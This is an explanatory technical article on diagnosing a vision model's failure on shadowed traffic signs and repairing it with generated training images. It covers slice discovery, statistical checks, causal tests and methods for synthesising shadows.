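# Repairing a Vision Model's Known Weakness with Generated Training Images

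## What it means to repair a vision model with generated images

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image and outputs a description of what it shows. Such a model can work well overall and still fail in one recognisable condition, such as when traffic signs are partly in shadow. Repairing it with generated images means making new pictures that show this condition, labelling them correctly, and training the model on them. The pictures can come from a simulator, from a program that edits existing photographs, or from a generative model, which is a network that produces images from a written description or another image. The "original model" is the network before this extra training, and the "repaired model" is the network after it, whether or not the repair succeeded.

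### What vision models output and how training shapes them

An image classifier assigns one or more categories, such as "stop sign", to a whole image. An object detector locates an unknown number of objects and gives each a category and a rectangle, called a bounding box. A semantic segmentation model assigns a category, such as road, building or tree, to every pixel. These definitions follow *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for validating image analysis. A generated image used for repair therefore needs only a category name for a classifier, but accurate bounding boxes for a detector and a complete map of pixel categories for a segmentation model.

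The image passes through the network's layers, each of which combines its input with adjustable numbers called weights. *Introduction to deep learning* (Shiloh-Perl and Giryes, 2020) explains that training updates these weights to minimise a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the correct label. Classifiers commonly use the cross-entropy loss, which, with one correct class, equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that class. An image of a stop sign adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 1.61 if the probability is 0.2. The backpropagation algorithm computes how each weight affects the loss, and the training program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

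A vision model learns to recognize shadowed signs from its training images, not from a rule written by a programmer. If such signs are rare in those images, they make up little of the total loss, and the model can reach a low loss without handling them. Adding more of them increases their share of the loss. The developer can then train a new network from scratch on the enlarged collection or fine-tune the original, which means continuing its training, usually on less data and with smaller steps.

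Four measures recur in experiments on such repairs:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of outputs that are correct | 94 of 100 images labelled correctly: 94% |
| Precision | Share of the model's detections that are correct | 10 boxes drawn, 8 of them on real signs: 80% |
| Recall | Share of the real objects that the model finds | 16 signs present, 8 found: 50% |
| Intersection-over-union (IoU) | Area that two regions share, divided by the area they cover together | 60 pixels shared, 100 covered in total: 0.6 |

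In detection, researchers use IoU to decide whether a predicted box is correct. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) accepts a box only if its IoU with the true box exceeds 0.5. In segmentation, IoU measures the quality of the predicted region, and researchers usually average it over the categories (mean IoU, or mIoU). Precision and recall need to be considered together, because a detector that draws boxes everywhere will find almost every sign, but most of its boxes will be wrong. A repaired model might find more shadowed signs only because it now labels many dark patches as signs, which would raise its recall but lower its precision.

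### Why a good average can go with a failing slice

A slice is the set of images that share a stated property, such as "traffic signs partly in shadow". *GH-ESD* (2025), a work on detection and segmentation, uses the term "error slice" for a slice on which a model fails systematically. Slice accuracy is accuracy computed only on the images in the slice.

Suppose that 95% of the test images are well lit and the model labels 96% of them correctly, while the other 5% are in shadow and the model labels 60% of those correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 96% + 0.05 × 60% = 94.2%. From this average alone, a developer would have no reason to suspect that the model gets two in five shadowed images wrong.

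A repair that raises accuracy on the slice from 60% to 90% lifts the average by only 1.5 points, to 95.7%. If the extra training also lowers accuracy on the well-lit images by 2 points, the average falls to 93.8%, below its starting value. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of both the weakness and the repair, so a developer needs separate figures for the slice and the well-lit images.

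*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes two real cases. In the first, a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays had a recall of 0.981 over all 643 fractures but 0.900 on the subtle ones. The difference was statistically significant, although there were only 38 subtle images, so a single case changes their recall by more than two percentage points. In the second, more troubling case, a model that detects collapsed lungs did far better on patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, than on patients without one. Its area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking of sick above healthy, was 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall score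 of 0.87 was a poor guide to performance on the untreated patients, who were in the greatest danger.

These two examples point to different causes. Subtle fractures were rare and hard to see, whereas the drain was a visible cue that happened to accompany the diagnosis. In *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures*, Sarkar (2026) calls the first kind of failure a coverage gap, where the training data contain too little of some condition, and the second a shortcut, where the model relies on a feature that should not matter. Sarkar fills a coverage gap with varied images of the missing condition, and treats a shortcut with matched pairs of images that differ only in the misleading feature.

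A model can perform poorly on a subclass simply because it is rare in the training data. Standard training minimises the average loss, and *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) shows, in a simplified mathematical model of the data, that this can leave performance on an underrepresented subclass arbitrarily poor.

### Generic and targeted augmentation

Augmentation means enlarging a training set with altered or newly made images. Generic augmentation alters existing images at random, with flips, crops or brightness changes. It takes little effort and needs no diagnosis because it doesn't target a particular failure. Targeted augmentation adds images made to show the condition in which the model fails.

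The argument for targeting a model's weaknesses is that an image the model already handles well adds little to the loss and so barely changes the weights. Sarkar calls generation without a diagnosis "open-loop" and argues that, if a model handles 95% of its inputs well, most randomly generated images are wasted.

This is plausible, but experiments do not always support it. In Sarkar's own test on simple drawn shapes, targeted images raised accuracy from 49.9% to 79.0%, while the same number of images sampled at random from a balanced collection raised it to 82.4%. The comparison favors random sampling because the collection already covered every test condition evenly, and developers rarely have such a collection. When they do, its broad coverage can substitute for diagnosing the model's weakness.

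*Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (Dobhal and Singh, 2026) gives a stronger reason for caution, because it shows that aiming generated images at a model's weak spots does not guarantee a better model. For the task of outlining camouflaged animals, Dobhal and Singh sorted 4,040 unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters by visual similarity, then chose 1,000 generated images that resembled the clusters where the model was least certain. These images improved the model's score by 0.0024 compared with 1,000 generated images chosen at random, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the score was near 0.70. That is about a third of the difference they required before calling it real. Choosing images by the model's true test error on each cluster, which no developer would know in practice, did not help either. The clusters came from an algorithm rather than a stated condition such as shadow, so repairs that start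 from a confirmed cause may still work.

The generated images may also be too easy. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) finds that images from several generation methods did not consistently do better than AugMix, a generic method that blends randomly altered copies of a photograph. When the researchers tested classifiers trained on real images, recall was 11% to 45% higher on hand-picked generated images than on real ones, depending on the generation method. Such images may have the right label and subject but contain little of what makes the real cases difficult.

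### The repair loop

A careful repair has five steps.

1. Confirm the weakness. The developer measures the slice separately and checks that the stated condition, and not something that tends to accompany it, causes the errors. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, flag a slice when it is rare and its accuracy lies below the overall accuracy by more than a fixed margin.
2. Make images that show the condition, either by editing existing photographs or by producing new scenes.
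3. Check the content and the labels. A person or a program, the filter, discards images that lack the intended condition or whose label no longer fits.
4. Train on the new images, normally together with the old ones.
5. Test the slice and everything else, on images that played no part in the training.

In the last step, the developer checks whether the repaired model makes fewer of the old errors and whether it makes new ones, which are images that the original model got right and the repaired model gets wrong. New errors can have no obvious connection with the repair. In one of Sarkar's experiments, a training penalty meant to end a model's reliance on cluttered backgrounds made it much more sensitive to camera angle. If the test reveals a remaining or new weakness, the developer returns to the first step, so the procedure is a loop.

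### Why shadow is a useful example

A cast shadow is the dark region on a surface where another object blocks the light. *Revisiting Shadow Detection* (2019) distinguishes it from a self shadow, which is the unlit part of the blocking object, and notes that a shadow's appearance depends on the object's shape, the direction and strength of the light, and the geometry of the surface behind. *A Reflectance Based Method For Shadow Detection and Removal* (Yarlagadda and Zhu, 2018) explains that a cast shadow reduces a surface's illuminance (the light that falls on it) but doesn't change its reflectance (the share of that light it sends back).

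A stop sign in shadow is still a stop sign, so its label and bounding box remain valid, but its pixel values change. For example, a paving stone might have a brightness of 180, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and the joint next to it a brightness of 150. A synthetic shadow with an attenuation factor of 0.6 reduces these values to 108 and 90, so the difference that marks the real edge shrinks from 30 to 18. At the border of the shadow, stone of brightness 180 meets stone of brightness 108, which creates a strong edge where no object begins or ends.

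*ShadowCast* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that shadows in aerial images make surfaces of one category look more varied and surfaces of different categories easier to confuse. Its method darkens parts of a training image and leaves the pixel-by-pixel label map unchanged. But if a shadow is so deep that nobody could identify a sign beneath it, the label is still formally correct, yet a model can learn little from the image.

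A tester can also run the same photograph through the model with and without a synthetic shadow, which isolates the shadow's effect. Most other weaknesses are harder to test this way.

### Alternatives and history

Generated images are one remedy among several. A developer can collect and label real photographs of the condition, which avoids artificial-looking images but takes time when the condition is rare. Retrieving photographs from another large collection is quicker, though Xu and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on retrieved failure cases can harm performance on images the model used to handle well. A developer can also give existing hard images more weight in the loss, for example with the focal loss that Shiloh-Perl and Giryes mention for unbalanced data, but this does not add examples that the collection lacks. The remaining option is to remove the shadows before recognition. *Shadow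 Detection* (2013) describes this step as unavoidable for robust tracking, and *Unveiling Deep Shadows* (2024) surveys the newer deep-learning methods for it. Yoon and colleagues object that errors in detecting shadows carry over into later stages, and that imperfect removal can alter parts of the image that were never in shadow.

Researchers developed the repair procedure over about eight years. In 2018 Dreossi and colleagues composed artificial road scenes, kept the ones that a car detector got wrong, and trained the detector on these counterexamples. Their scenes came from a purpose-built generator with a fixed stock of cars and backgrounds. From 2022, text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, made a wider range of scenes possible. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*,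 used one to search for weaknesses and found that a standard classifier failed on 0.48% of generated pictures of flies but on 4.11% of those that showed the fly on a flower. In 2025 Xu and colleagues edited real training photographs to show the failing condition and used a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to check each result before training. *RailSyn* (2026) applied diagnosis-guided generation to detecting foreign objects on railway tracks. Its bad-weather branch added 200 generated images to 398 real ones, and the detector reached an average precision of 73.1%, compared with 72.6% for a simpler filter-based augmentation. Both figures come from clean validation images, so they don't show how much the detector improved in bad weather.

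## Finding the weakness and checking that shadow causes it

A report that a model "fails in shadow" often begins with a few images the model got wrong that somebody happened to notice. Before making any training images, the developer needs to turn the report into a claim that a test could refute. The claim has to specify the objects, the amount of shadow, the performance measure and the comparison images. For example, a developer might claim that the classifier labels traffic signs correctly less often when shadow covers 20% to 80% of the sign than when the sign is fully lit. Shadowed signs may differ from lit ones in other ways too, so the developer also needs to test whether shadow causes the errors.

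### A definition of a failing slice

Xu and colleagues write their two conditions for a failing slice, rarity and low accuracy, as inequalities. The first concerns the training data, and the second concerns the validation set, a labelled collection that the developer keeps out of training and uses to check the model. A slice fails if

- it makes up less than a share ρ (rho) of the training images: |S| < ρ × |D|, where |S| and |D| are the numbers of training images in the slice and in total; and
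- its accuracy on the validation set lies more than ε (epsilon) below the overall accuracy: Acc(S) < Acc(all) − ε.

In their main experiments they set ρ to 0.05 and ε to 0.01.

For example, a training set might contain 20,000 photographs of traffic signs, 600 of which show a sign partly in shadow. That is 3%, below the 5% limit. The validation set has 4,000 photographs, 120 of them shadowed. The model labels 84 of those 120 correctly (70%) and 3,686 of the other 3,880 (95%), so its overall accuracy is 3,770 of 4,000, or 94.25%. Accuracy on the shadowed slice is 24.25 points lower, so the slice meets both conditions.

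*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) instead compares a slice with the images outside it, which gives a gap of 25 points here. If the slice makes up a share *s* of the validation set, its gap to the overall figure is (1 − *s*) times its gap to the remaining images. The choice hardly matters for a rare slice. But if half of the photographs were in shadow, the gap to the overall figure would be only half the gap to the lit images, so comparing shadowed with lit images is safer.

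The rarity condition is there because generated images can only supply what the training data lack. A rare slice with good accuracy needs no repair, and in one experiment Xu and colleagues lowered accuracy on such a slice by generating images for it. A common slice with low accuracy is the more important case for shadows, because street photographs taken in sunshine contain many of them. A developer may find that a fifth of the training signs are shadowed. Low accuracy on those signs is still a weakness, but a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation, and there is less reason to expect more images to help.

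### Ways to find failing slices

If the developer already suspects shadow, the most direct method is to label it. Annotators can mark each sign as lit or shadowed, or a program can compute the shadowed share of each bounding box from a shadow mask, a map of which pixels lie in shadow and how fully. The developer then calculates accuracy for each group.

Evidence from chest X-rays supports using such labels where they exist. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained classifiers for an enlarged heart on data with very few side-view images of the condition, then searched automatically for the resulting weakness. They measured Precision@10, the share of the ten highest-ranked images in a discovered slice that belong to the failing group. A search using only the records attached to the images, which include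 the viewing direction, scored 0.909, compared with 0.621 for a search using only the images. The records-only score fell to 0.364 when the weakness came from wrong diagnostic labels in the training data, and more than half of those runs found no valid slice.

Without such labels, the developer has to discover the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino, an influential early system for doing this. It converts every image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists. The network that produces the embeddings was trained on images and text together, so it can also convert a phrase such as "a bird on water" into an embedding that can be compared with those of images. Domino groups images that have similar embeddings, labels and predictions to find clusters with many errors, then looks for a phrase whose embedding is close to each cluster. Eyuboglu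 and colleagues tested it on 1,235 cases with a known failing slice. Domino identified the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. An embedding that groups photographs mainly by subject could scatter shadowed signs over many clusters, which would make that slice harder to find.

Later systems name the attributes first and then form the slices. HiBug (2023) uses a language model to suggest attributes that might matter, such as color or hair, and a second model to assign each image a value for each attribute. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) found that this approach concentrated on the main object and neglected its surroundings. HiBug2 therefore also covers the background and properties of the whole image, including lighting, which a search for shadow problems needs. It obtains some attributes by having a model compare pairs of images and list the differences.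 It then goes through combinations of attribute values, skips those with fewer than 10 images, and reports those where performance is at least 0.2 below the overall figure.

HiBug2 reported 1,086 failing slices for one classifier of five kinds of bear. Chen and colleagues used these slices to choose more real images for training. Accuracy on a separate test set rose from 0.780 to 0.839, compared with 0.817 for the same number of images chosen at random. Most of the gain came from having more data, although in object detection the targeted images helped while random ones gave almost no improvement.

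Chen and colleagues also found that the worst tenth of slices overlapped by 86% on average among four object detectors, but by 31% among three classifiers. They conclude that the detectors struggled with inherently hard images, while the classifiers' failures depended more on their training data. A developer can test several models on shadowed signs in the same way. If they all fail, the signs may be hard to read, though models trained on similar data can also share the same weaknesses.

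### Finding slices of objects rather than images

A detector may find four cars in an image and miss a fifth in shadow. Methods that give each image one score combine the miss with the four correct detections. *GH-ESD* instead separately scores each correct detection, each missed object and each box drawn around the wrong thing.

The method has three stages. First, a language model receives a description of the task and lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes regions of sample images, and these descriptions yield further candidates. Second, the vision-language model judges whether each region matches each candidate. The program reads the model's internal scores for the answers "yes" and "no", written *z*, and turns them into a number between 0 and 1:

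*c* = exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) / (exp(*z*<sub>yes</sub>) + exp(*z*<sub>no</sub>))

Third, the program checks whether errors become more frequent as *c* rises. It discards regions with *c* of 0.5 or less and sorts the rest. It then slides a window along the sorted list, fits a straight line at each position, and keeps the candidate if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

That last rule is lenient because a window can hold as few as five regions, and taking the steepest of many slopes favors chance patterns. The researchers also tried a stricter rule that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation between *c* and the errors. Its F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the lenient rule, so a developer can use the stricter rule without lowering the F1 score.

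The researchers built a benchmark from over 12,000 photographs. Three specialists defined 42 failing slices, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It listed 102 slices to HiBug2's 3,666, and 74% of them matched a slice the specialists had defined, compared with 36% for HiBug2. Most of GH-ESD's performance came from the language model's prior knowledge. Candidates from that knowledge alone reached 0.62, while those drawn from the images alone reached 0.21. These scores are limited evidence about shadows, because none of the 42 slices concerns them and because the researchers replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with correct ones, which removed the stray errors that a real search has to deal with.

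GH-ESD also includes a repair that generates no images. The researchers searched a detector's existing training photographs for the slice "bicycle partially occluded by a person" and fine-tuned the detector with a loss that gave these cases more weight. Mean average precision for bicycles, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, rose from 27.20 to 33.59, compared with 28.58 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same photographs. The comparison is imperfect because the reweighted run used a learning rate (the size of each training step) five times that of the ordinary run. The figures also cover all bicycles, so they do not show how much the detector improved on the partly hidden ones.

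### Telling a real gap from chance

A slice accuracy is an estimate from a limited number of images, and a different set of shadowed signs would give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It comes from a procedure that captures the true accuracy in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* images, a common approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

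Suppose that the model labels 90% of all validation images correctly but only 84% of the shadowed ones.

| Shadowed images | Labelled correctly | Slice accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 84% | 73.8% to 94.2% |
| 500 | 420 | 84% | 80.8% to 87.2% |

With 50 images the interval includes 90%, so the slice may be no worse than the rest, but with 500 images the interval excludes 90%. An observed gap of six points can be distinguished from chance with about 145 images, but a developer who collects only that many will miss a true gap of this size about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 290 images. These numbers assume independent images. Five hundred video frames of the same ten signs carry much less information than images of 500 different signs.

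Published repairs sometimes rest on fewer images than this. Xu and colleagues treated pink objects as a failing slice for one classifier because its accuracy on them was 69.90%, compared with 71.81% overall. The percentages fit a slice of 103 images, so the model got about two fewer right than it would have at its overall accuracy. The confidence interval for the 69.90% runs from roughly 61% to 79%. After the repair, accuracy on the slice was 74.76%, or five more images classified correctly.

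Chance becomes a bigger problem when a program searches many slices. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a slice of 10 images is 78%, the same as elsewhere. This was the bear classifier's rounded test accuracy before its repair. The model will still get five or fewer of the 10 right about 5% of the time, a score low enough to meet HiBug2's threshold. Among 1,000 such slices, about 50 would look like failures. Larger slices produce far fewer false alarms, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the 1,086 reported slices were accidental, but there is reason to doubt the smallest ones.

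*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in searches where a language model looks for patterns in the behavior of generative models. The false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported patterns that are not real, was often between 0.4 and 0.95. The paper's simplest remedy uses half of the available queries to find candidate patterns and the other half to test them, then applies a statistical rule that requires stronger evidence when there are more candidates. This lowered the rate to about the target of 0.1, but the searches also found 36% fewer real patterns on average. The paper did not study image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to any search that proposes many slices and reports the worst.

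### Why the worst slices tend to improve without a repair

A slice selected for its low score will usually score higher on a new sample of images, an effect called regression to the mean. A low score can come from a real weakness, from bad luck with the images, or from both. Choosing the lowest of many scores favors slices with bad luck, which usually won't recur in a new sample.

If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of 100 slices, none of the slices is a weakness. With only 50 test images per slice, the scores will still vary, and the lowest will typically be about 78%. If the developer picks that slice, trains on generated images that have no effect, and tests on 50 new images from the slice, the expected score is 90%, so the repair will seem to have gained 12 points.

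Testing the repaired model on the original images removes only part of the problem. The difficult photographs stay the same, but training involves chance, since a network usually starts from random weights and sees the images in random order. Some of the errors that made the slice look bad may therefore disappear when the model is retrained, even without the generated images. Xu and colleagues selected their slices and measured their repairs on the same validation set, so part of the five-image gain on pink objects could be due to chance. Retraining the model on the original data alone, from several random starts, would show how large this effect is.

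The remedy is to pick the slice on one set of images, then measure the original model again on a second set and compare the repaired model with that second figure. Chen and colleagues did this, using a different test set from the one they had searched for slices. If the gap is much smaller on the second set, the developer finds out before generating any images.

### Testing whether the shadow is the cause

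A gap that remains after these checks may still have a cause other than shadow. Shadowed photographs are more often taken in the early morning or late afternoon, on narrow streets or on tree-lined roads, and they may show different types of sign.

Suppose leaves partly cover many signs beneath trees, so the model labels 70% of these signs correctly, shadowed or not, and 95% of all others. If 80% of the shadowed signs stand beneath trees, accuracy on shadowed signs is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 95% = 75%. If only 10% of the lit signs stand beneath trees, accuracy on lit signs is 92.5%. The gap is 17.5 points even though shadow has no effect, and training on images with added shadows would not fix the problem with leaves. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with image generators, whose failures on a fixed test set often combine several attributes, making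 it hard to isolate the responsible one.

One check is to compare the model's results on shadowed and lit signs that are otherwise similar, such as signs of the same type on the same kind of road. This needs enough images in every group and only accounts for differences that somebody recorded. A stronger, controlled test runs the model on the same photograph with and without a synthetic shadow. Place, time and sign type are then identical, so they cannot explain a change in the output.

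The tester might add a shadow to 500 lit photographs and find that the model gets 60 wrong only with the shadow and 10 wrong only without it. The shadow then causes a net 50 more errors, which lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points. If the shadow made errors no more likely, the 70 photographs whose results changed would split roughly evenly between the two groups, and a split of 60 to 10 would be extremely unlikely.

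The edit could still mislead. A synthetic shadow with an unnaturally sharp border may confuse the model in a way no real shadow would. The model might also respond to reduced brightness in general, which the tester can check by darkening the whole photograph by the same factor. The tester should also compare the size of the effect with the original gap. If real shadowed signs score 25 points lower than lit ones and synthetic shadows lower the score by only 10, either something else contributes to the gap or the synthetic shadows are easier for the model than real ones.

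Rendered scenes give the tester more control than photographs, because a program calculates the light from a three-dimensional model of the scene. *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for testing vision models on rendered scenes. The user supplies object models and surroundings and chooses what to vary, such as viewpoint, background or surface texture. The tool then renders the combinations, runs the vision model on them and records the results.

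Leclerc and colleagues' experiment with a coffee mug shows how to test a suspected cause. A standard classifier did worse when the inside of the mug was visible. They noticed that mugs in its training photographs usually contained coffee, and suspected that the classifier relied on the contents. They rendered the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee and kept everything else the same, so any change in the classifier's answer had to come from the liquid. The answer stayed constant across all liquids for only 20.7% of the viewpoints. The classifier was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its answers toward categories such as "bucket" and "pill bottle".

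A shadow test should cover many backgrounds, sizes and viewpoints, because a result from one scene may not hold in others. In Leclerc and colleagues' tests, the classifier usually recognised an orange shown at double size but failed at that size in one sunlit mountain landscape. 3DB can simulate the light at different times of day, but this changes the color and direction of the light along with the shadows. To isolate the shadow's effect, a tester would keep the sun fixed and add or remove an object outside the picture that blocks the sunlight. Leclerc and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

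A rendered test also has to predict what happens with real photographs. For each of several objects, Leclerc and colleagues chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, rebuilt them in a real room and photographed them. The classifier's result on the photograph matched its result on the rendered scene in 85% of cases, where guessing would give about 50%. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, whose reflections are hard to reproduce. Traffic signs may have the same problem because they are reflective too. The classifier also struggled to recognise some object models even in a simple pose on a white background. It recognised the rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for real photographs of bowls. A tester should therefore confirm that the model recognises the rendered sign in full light before drawing conclusions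 from its errors in shadow.

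## Adding shadows to existing photographs

Once the tests show that shadow causes the errors, the developer can make training images from existing labelled photographs. A program darkens only part of each photograph. The controlled test in the previous section uses the same kind of edit, so an unrealistic shadow can distort both the diagnosis and the repair.

### The four steps

1. Choose a mask. The shadow mask sets the position, shape and softness of the shadow.
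2. Choose a darkness. The program computes a darkened copy of the whole photograph.
3. Blend. The program takes pixels from the darkened copy inside the shadow and from the original outside it, and mixes the two along the border.
4. Keep the label, which remains valid.

Le and Samaras (2019), in *Shadow Removal via Shadow Image Decomposition*, write the blend as

*I*<sub>shadow</sub> = α × *I*<sub>lit</sub> + (1 − α) × *I*<sub>dark</sub>

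Here *I*<sub>lit</sub> is the original photograph, *I*<sub>dark</sub> is the darkened copy, and α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. It is 1 in full light and 0 in the umbra, the part of a shadow where the blocking object hides the whole light source. It changes gradually across the penumbra, where the object hides only part of the source. Some programs use the opposite convention, with 1 for full shadow.

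The paving stone from the first section has a brightness of 180 in the light and 108 in the shadow. If the penumbra is three pixels wide, with α at 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the brightness falls from 180 through 162, 144 and 126 to 108. With a binary mask, which allows only 0 and 1, the whole drop happens between two neighboring pixels. When Le and Samaras used the model in reverse to remove shadows, a binary mask left a visible line along the border.

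A shadow's edge should be softer the farther the blocking object is from the surface. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so the blurred border, or penumbra, widens by roughly one centimetre for every metre of distance. A branch five metres from a traffic sign casts a shadow with a border about five centimetres wide, while another sign on the same pole casts a shadow with an almost sharp edge.

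It isn't clear that soft edges make better training images. Yoon and colleagues slightly blurred the edges of ShadowCast's shadows but went back to hard ones because the models trained on the blurred version were less accurate. They caution that the blur also weakened the shadow just inside its border, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softer edges.

### How dark to make the shadow

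The simplest way to darken a photograph is to multiply its red, green and blue (RGB) values by an attenuation factor, but this usually doesn't reduce the light by the same factor, because the stored values aren't proportional to physical brightness. Most image files use the sRGB encoding, which Stokes et al. (1996) proposed in *A Standard Default Color Space for the Internet*. In this encoding, a value halfway between black and white represents only 21.4% of white's physical brightness (Nayuki, *sRGB transform library*).

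For all but the darkest pixels, a stored value *v*, on a scale from 0 to 1, stands for this share of white's light:

light = ((*v* + 0.055) / 1.055)<sup>2.4</sup>

A grey pixel with a stored value of 200 out of 255 (78.4%) represents 57.8% of white's light. Halving that light gives 28.9%, which converts back to a stored value of about 146. Halving the stored value instead gives 100, which represents 12.7% of white's light, or only 22% of the pixel's original light. An attenuation factor of 0.5 therefore produces a much darker shadow when the program applies it to the stored values instead of the light.

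Nayuki argues that proper image processing requires calculating with light intensities rather than stored pixel values. For shadows, though, scaling the stored values is a reasonable shortcut, because the encoding is close to a power function. Halving the light multiplies the stored value by a similar factor across most of the range, about 0.73 for a pixel of 200 and 0.68 for a pixel of 50. It matters whether a factor applies to the light or to the stored value. ShadowCast applies factors from 0.5 to 0.8 to the stored values, which leaves a pixel of 200 with between 22% and 61% of its light.

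In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) study how shadows mislead traffic-sign classifiers. To add a shadow, they convert each pixel to the LAB color space, which separates lightness (L) from two color values, A (green to red) and B (blue to yellow). They then multiply L by a factor *k* and leave A and B unchanged.

To check this rule, they compared the shadowed and lit areas of 400 images from SBU, a dataset of photographs with marked shadows. The mean ratio of shadowed to lit values was 0.43 for L, 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B. The ratios for A and B varied little from image to image. Two other color spaces, YUV and HSL, fitted the rule less well. With *k* at 0.43, the pixel with a value of 200 drops to about 81 and keeps roughly 14% of its light, which is darker than ShadowCast's deepest shadow.

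There are two reasons not to treat 0.43 as the correct value. The ratio for L varied widely between images, and Zhong and colleagues tried factors from 0.2 to 0.7. The ratio also compares different surfaces, so if the shadowed areas contain more asphalt and foliage than the lit ones, part of the difference comes from the materials and not from the shadow. The ratio of 0.90 for B means that real shadows are somewhat bluer than the lit areas, which the rule leaves out.

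### Models based on the physics of light

A surface in the sun receives direct light from the sun and ambient light from the sky and surroundings. An object that casts a shadow blocks all of the direct light and some of the ambient light. If *R* is the surface's reflectance and *a* is the share of ambient light that still arrives, then

*I*<sub>lit</sub> = (*L*<sub>direct</sub> + *L*<sub>ambient</sub>) × *R*

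*I*<sub>dark</sub> = *a* × *L*<sub>ambient</sub> × *R*

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *I*<sub>lit</sub> = *w* × *I*<sub>dark</sub> + *b*, where *w* = 1/*a* and *b* = *L*<sub>direct</sub> × *R*. To add a shadow, the program computes the dark pixel as *I*<sub>dark</sub> = (*I*<sub>lit</sub> − *b*) / *w*.

Le and Samaras estimate *w* and *b* separately for red, green and blue from pairs of photographs of the same scene with and without a shadow. They first trim five pixels from the edge of the shadow mask so that the penumbra does not affect the estimate. They then multiply *w* by 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.2 and put the altered shadow back into the shadow-free photograph. A larger *w* gives a darker shadow. This produces 5,320 new images, four for each original, but they all show the original shadows in their original positions.

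Le and Samaras use one value of *b* for the whole umbra, but *b* contains the reflectance, so it should be larger for white paint than for asphalt. Under the same assumptions, dividing the second equation by the first cancels the reflectance and makes the dark pixel a fixed fraction of the lit one, with a separate fraction for each color. A constant *b* is therefore better understood as a convenient fit to the values that cameras store than as a result of the physics.

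The fit does seem to be a good one. Inoue and Yamasaki (2021), in *Learning from Synthetic Shadows for Shadow Detection and Removal*, plotted shadowed against lit values in examples from two datasets and found that straight lines described them well. Their system, SynShadow, uses the same model but needs no paired photographs, because it draws the parameters at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, it computes each color channel as

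*I*<sub>dark</sub> = *s* / (1 − *l*<sub>green</sub>) × (*I*<sub>lit</sub> − *l*)

and sets negative results to 0. The number *l*, which differs between the channels, is the lit value at which a pixel turns black. The number *s* is the value to which white falls in the green channel. SynShadow draws *s* evenly between 0.1 and 0.9 and *l*<sub>green</sub> evenly between 0 and 0.25. It then sets *l* about 0.05 higher for red and about 0.05 lower for blue, with some random variation, so red loses the most and the shadow turns bluish. Inoue and Yamasaki observed this pattern in real photographs and suspect that it comes from the blue sky, which supplies much of the ambient light outdoors. If the fraction in the formula exceeds 1, the program draws new parameters.

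The table shows what each method does to the same grey pixel with a stored value of 200.

| Method | Setting | Stored value in shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the light | × 0.5 | 146 |
| Scale the stored RGB values | × 0.5 | 100 |
| Scale lightness in LAB | × 0.43 | 81 |
| SynShadow | Middle of each range | Red 89, green 96, blue 103 |
| Gamma correction | Exponent 2 | 157 |

Gamma correction raises each stored pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a fixed power. It is a poor model of shadow because 1 raised to any power is still 1, so the white face of a traffic sign would stay white. Inoue and Yamasaki compared their own shadow model with gamma correction, random color changes and simplified versions of the model, and the full model produced the best shadow-removal networks overall.

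They also argue against using a neural network to set a shadow's darkness. An earlier system, Shadow Matting GAN, learned from pairs of real photographs to draw a shadow within a given mask. It produces only one result for each photograph and mask, whereas the formula can produce hundreds that differ in darkness and tint.

### Where to put the shadow

The easiest masks to make are random shapes. *RandomShadow*, a function in the Python library Albumentations, darkens one or two random five-sided polygons. By default, it alters half of the images and places the polygons in the lower half of the picture. In a street photograph, this keeps shadows off the sky but also misses many traffic signs, which tend to stand above the road. A developer repairing a weakness on shadowed signs has to change the region, or most of the added shadows will fall on the road.

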